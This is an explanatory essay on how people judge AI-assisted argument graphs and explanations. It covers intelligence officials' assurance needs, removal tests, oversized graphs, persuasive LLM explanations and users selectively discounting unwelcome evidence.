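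The senior officials examined these outputs much more closely than they would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration from sources that people could check. A removal test fits this request well, because removing every AI-derived item from an assessment would show whether the corroboration alone is enough to support the judgement.

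Officials were also more confident in AI for identifying events than for working out causes. They would use it to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for high-stakes action. By that standard, they might trust an AI system to notice a pattern of fires but not to conclude that one of them was arson.

Only a minority of the senior officials asked for technical detail, such as the model's training and past performance. Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend a final assessment that non-technical readers can understand, with further detail available on request. Most participants thought analysts usually need to disclose only that they used AI. But Hughes and colleagues note that an error in a crucial AI-derived insight can invalidate the whole assessment, and they want formal guidance on when to disclose more. That guidance could use a removal test, requiring details whenever deleting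 the AI-derived items changes the judgement.

The study ran from June 2023 to January 2024, and Hughes and colleagues expected officials to ask for less assurance as AI became more familiar. The study also recorded what officials said they wanted, which may differ from what would improve their decisions.

### Graphs that are too large to read

The graph of four legal briefs described earlier had 40 arguments and 92 links. An official with ten minutes won't read a graph that size, nor will most people deciding whether to believe a chatbot. ArgTrust let users hide detail and focus on one argument at a time, but the psychology students still found the scenario harder to analyse with it.

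One response is to show people only the decisive items. The closest evidence for this comes from *To Believe or Not To Believe*, where people did as well with a few passages as with a whole document. This supports showing people less, but it doesn't establish whether decisive items are the right ones to show, because the study's search program chose passages by the words they shared with the query. A search like that for evidence of arson could easily miss the anonymous note, which isn't about the cause of the fire.

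A shorter explanation can also leave out evidence that matters. In a formative study for Graphionale, Wang and colleagues told a language model to turn text into a map whose arrows show support but never opposition. Such a map is simple, but it would omit the note, whose only role is to attack the electrician's report. Similarly, a list of decisive items must include sets as well as single items, or it would miss duplicated evidence.

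### Persuasive arguments for wrong conclusions

Language models can write a plausible argument for almost anything. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier research showing that people tend to believe long written explanations that sound plausible, without looking closely at their accuracy or logic. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, people relied on the AI more when its explanations were neutral or mildly persuasive, but this effect seemed to weaken as the explanations became extreme. A restrained argument for a wrong conclusion may therefore do more harm than an exaggerated one. This risk applies to argument graphs, which look restrained when they show scores to two decimal places.

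A graph also shows the objections to a claim, but people may learn to ignore them because they are always on display. Showing them only when a user seems too trusting might work better. *Adjust for Trust* similarly proposes timing explanations according to how much the user trusts the AI.

The objections also have to be relevant. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) describes an experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues in which an AI assistant flagged cases that experts were likely to disagree about and presented arguments for the conflicting answers. This led experts to review more of the contentious cases, but how accurately they corrected the AI's suggestions depended on how relevant its arguments were.

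Another reply is to let people question the system. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants discussed questions with a version of GPT-3.5, now a very old model. There was no evidence that they were more accurate than the model alone. In 40 cases, however, they overcame a wrong guess by getting the model to contradict itself, by piecing together its answers to different questions, or both. So some people can find a weak point by probing, even if the average user gains little.

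### Doubting only the unwelcome evidence

A tool that lets users lower the score of weak evidence also lets them lower the score of evidence they dislike. Suppose a user of the three-item arson file would prefer the fire to have been an accident. The user lowers the laboratory report from 0.60 to 0.53 and the note from 0.30 to 0.23, and raises the electrician's report from 0.65 to 0.72. Each score moves by only 0.07, and each change would be easy to defend. Yet the score for the claim of arson falls from 0.5725 to about 0.488, and the claim no longer stands.

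Users may not notice that they are discounting evidence selectively. One participant in the ArgTrust study wrote approvingly, "When I put how I felt into numbers, it organized and simplified my concerns". Such a tool can help people see what their views imply, but it can also present their own feelings to them as a calculated result. Hughes and colleagues list confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits existing beliefs, among the risks that AI may amplify in intelligence work. None of the evaluations of argumentation tools measured how often users discount evidence selectively.

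Some safeguards follow from how the tools work. If users set the scores before they see the verdict, they can't adjust them to get the verdict they want. If a doubt about a source has to apply to everything it supplied, as it should for the residents of Kish, users can't reject only the reports they dislike.

A tool can also record every change, who made it and why. A colleague could then see that a user had tried five scores for the laboratory report and stopped at the first one that overturned the claim. The analysts who assessed CISpaces would probably accept such a record. One of them defined a robust analysis as one with an audit trail of how the conclusion developed, and all six wanted provenance records that nobody could edit and that stayed out of the way until needed. No one has tested whether being recorded would make analysts fairer to unwelcome evidence.
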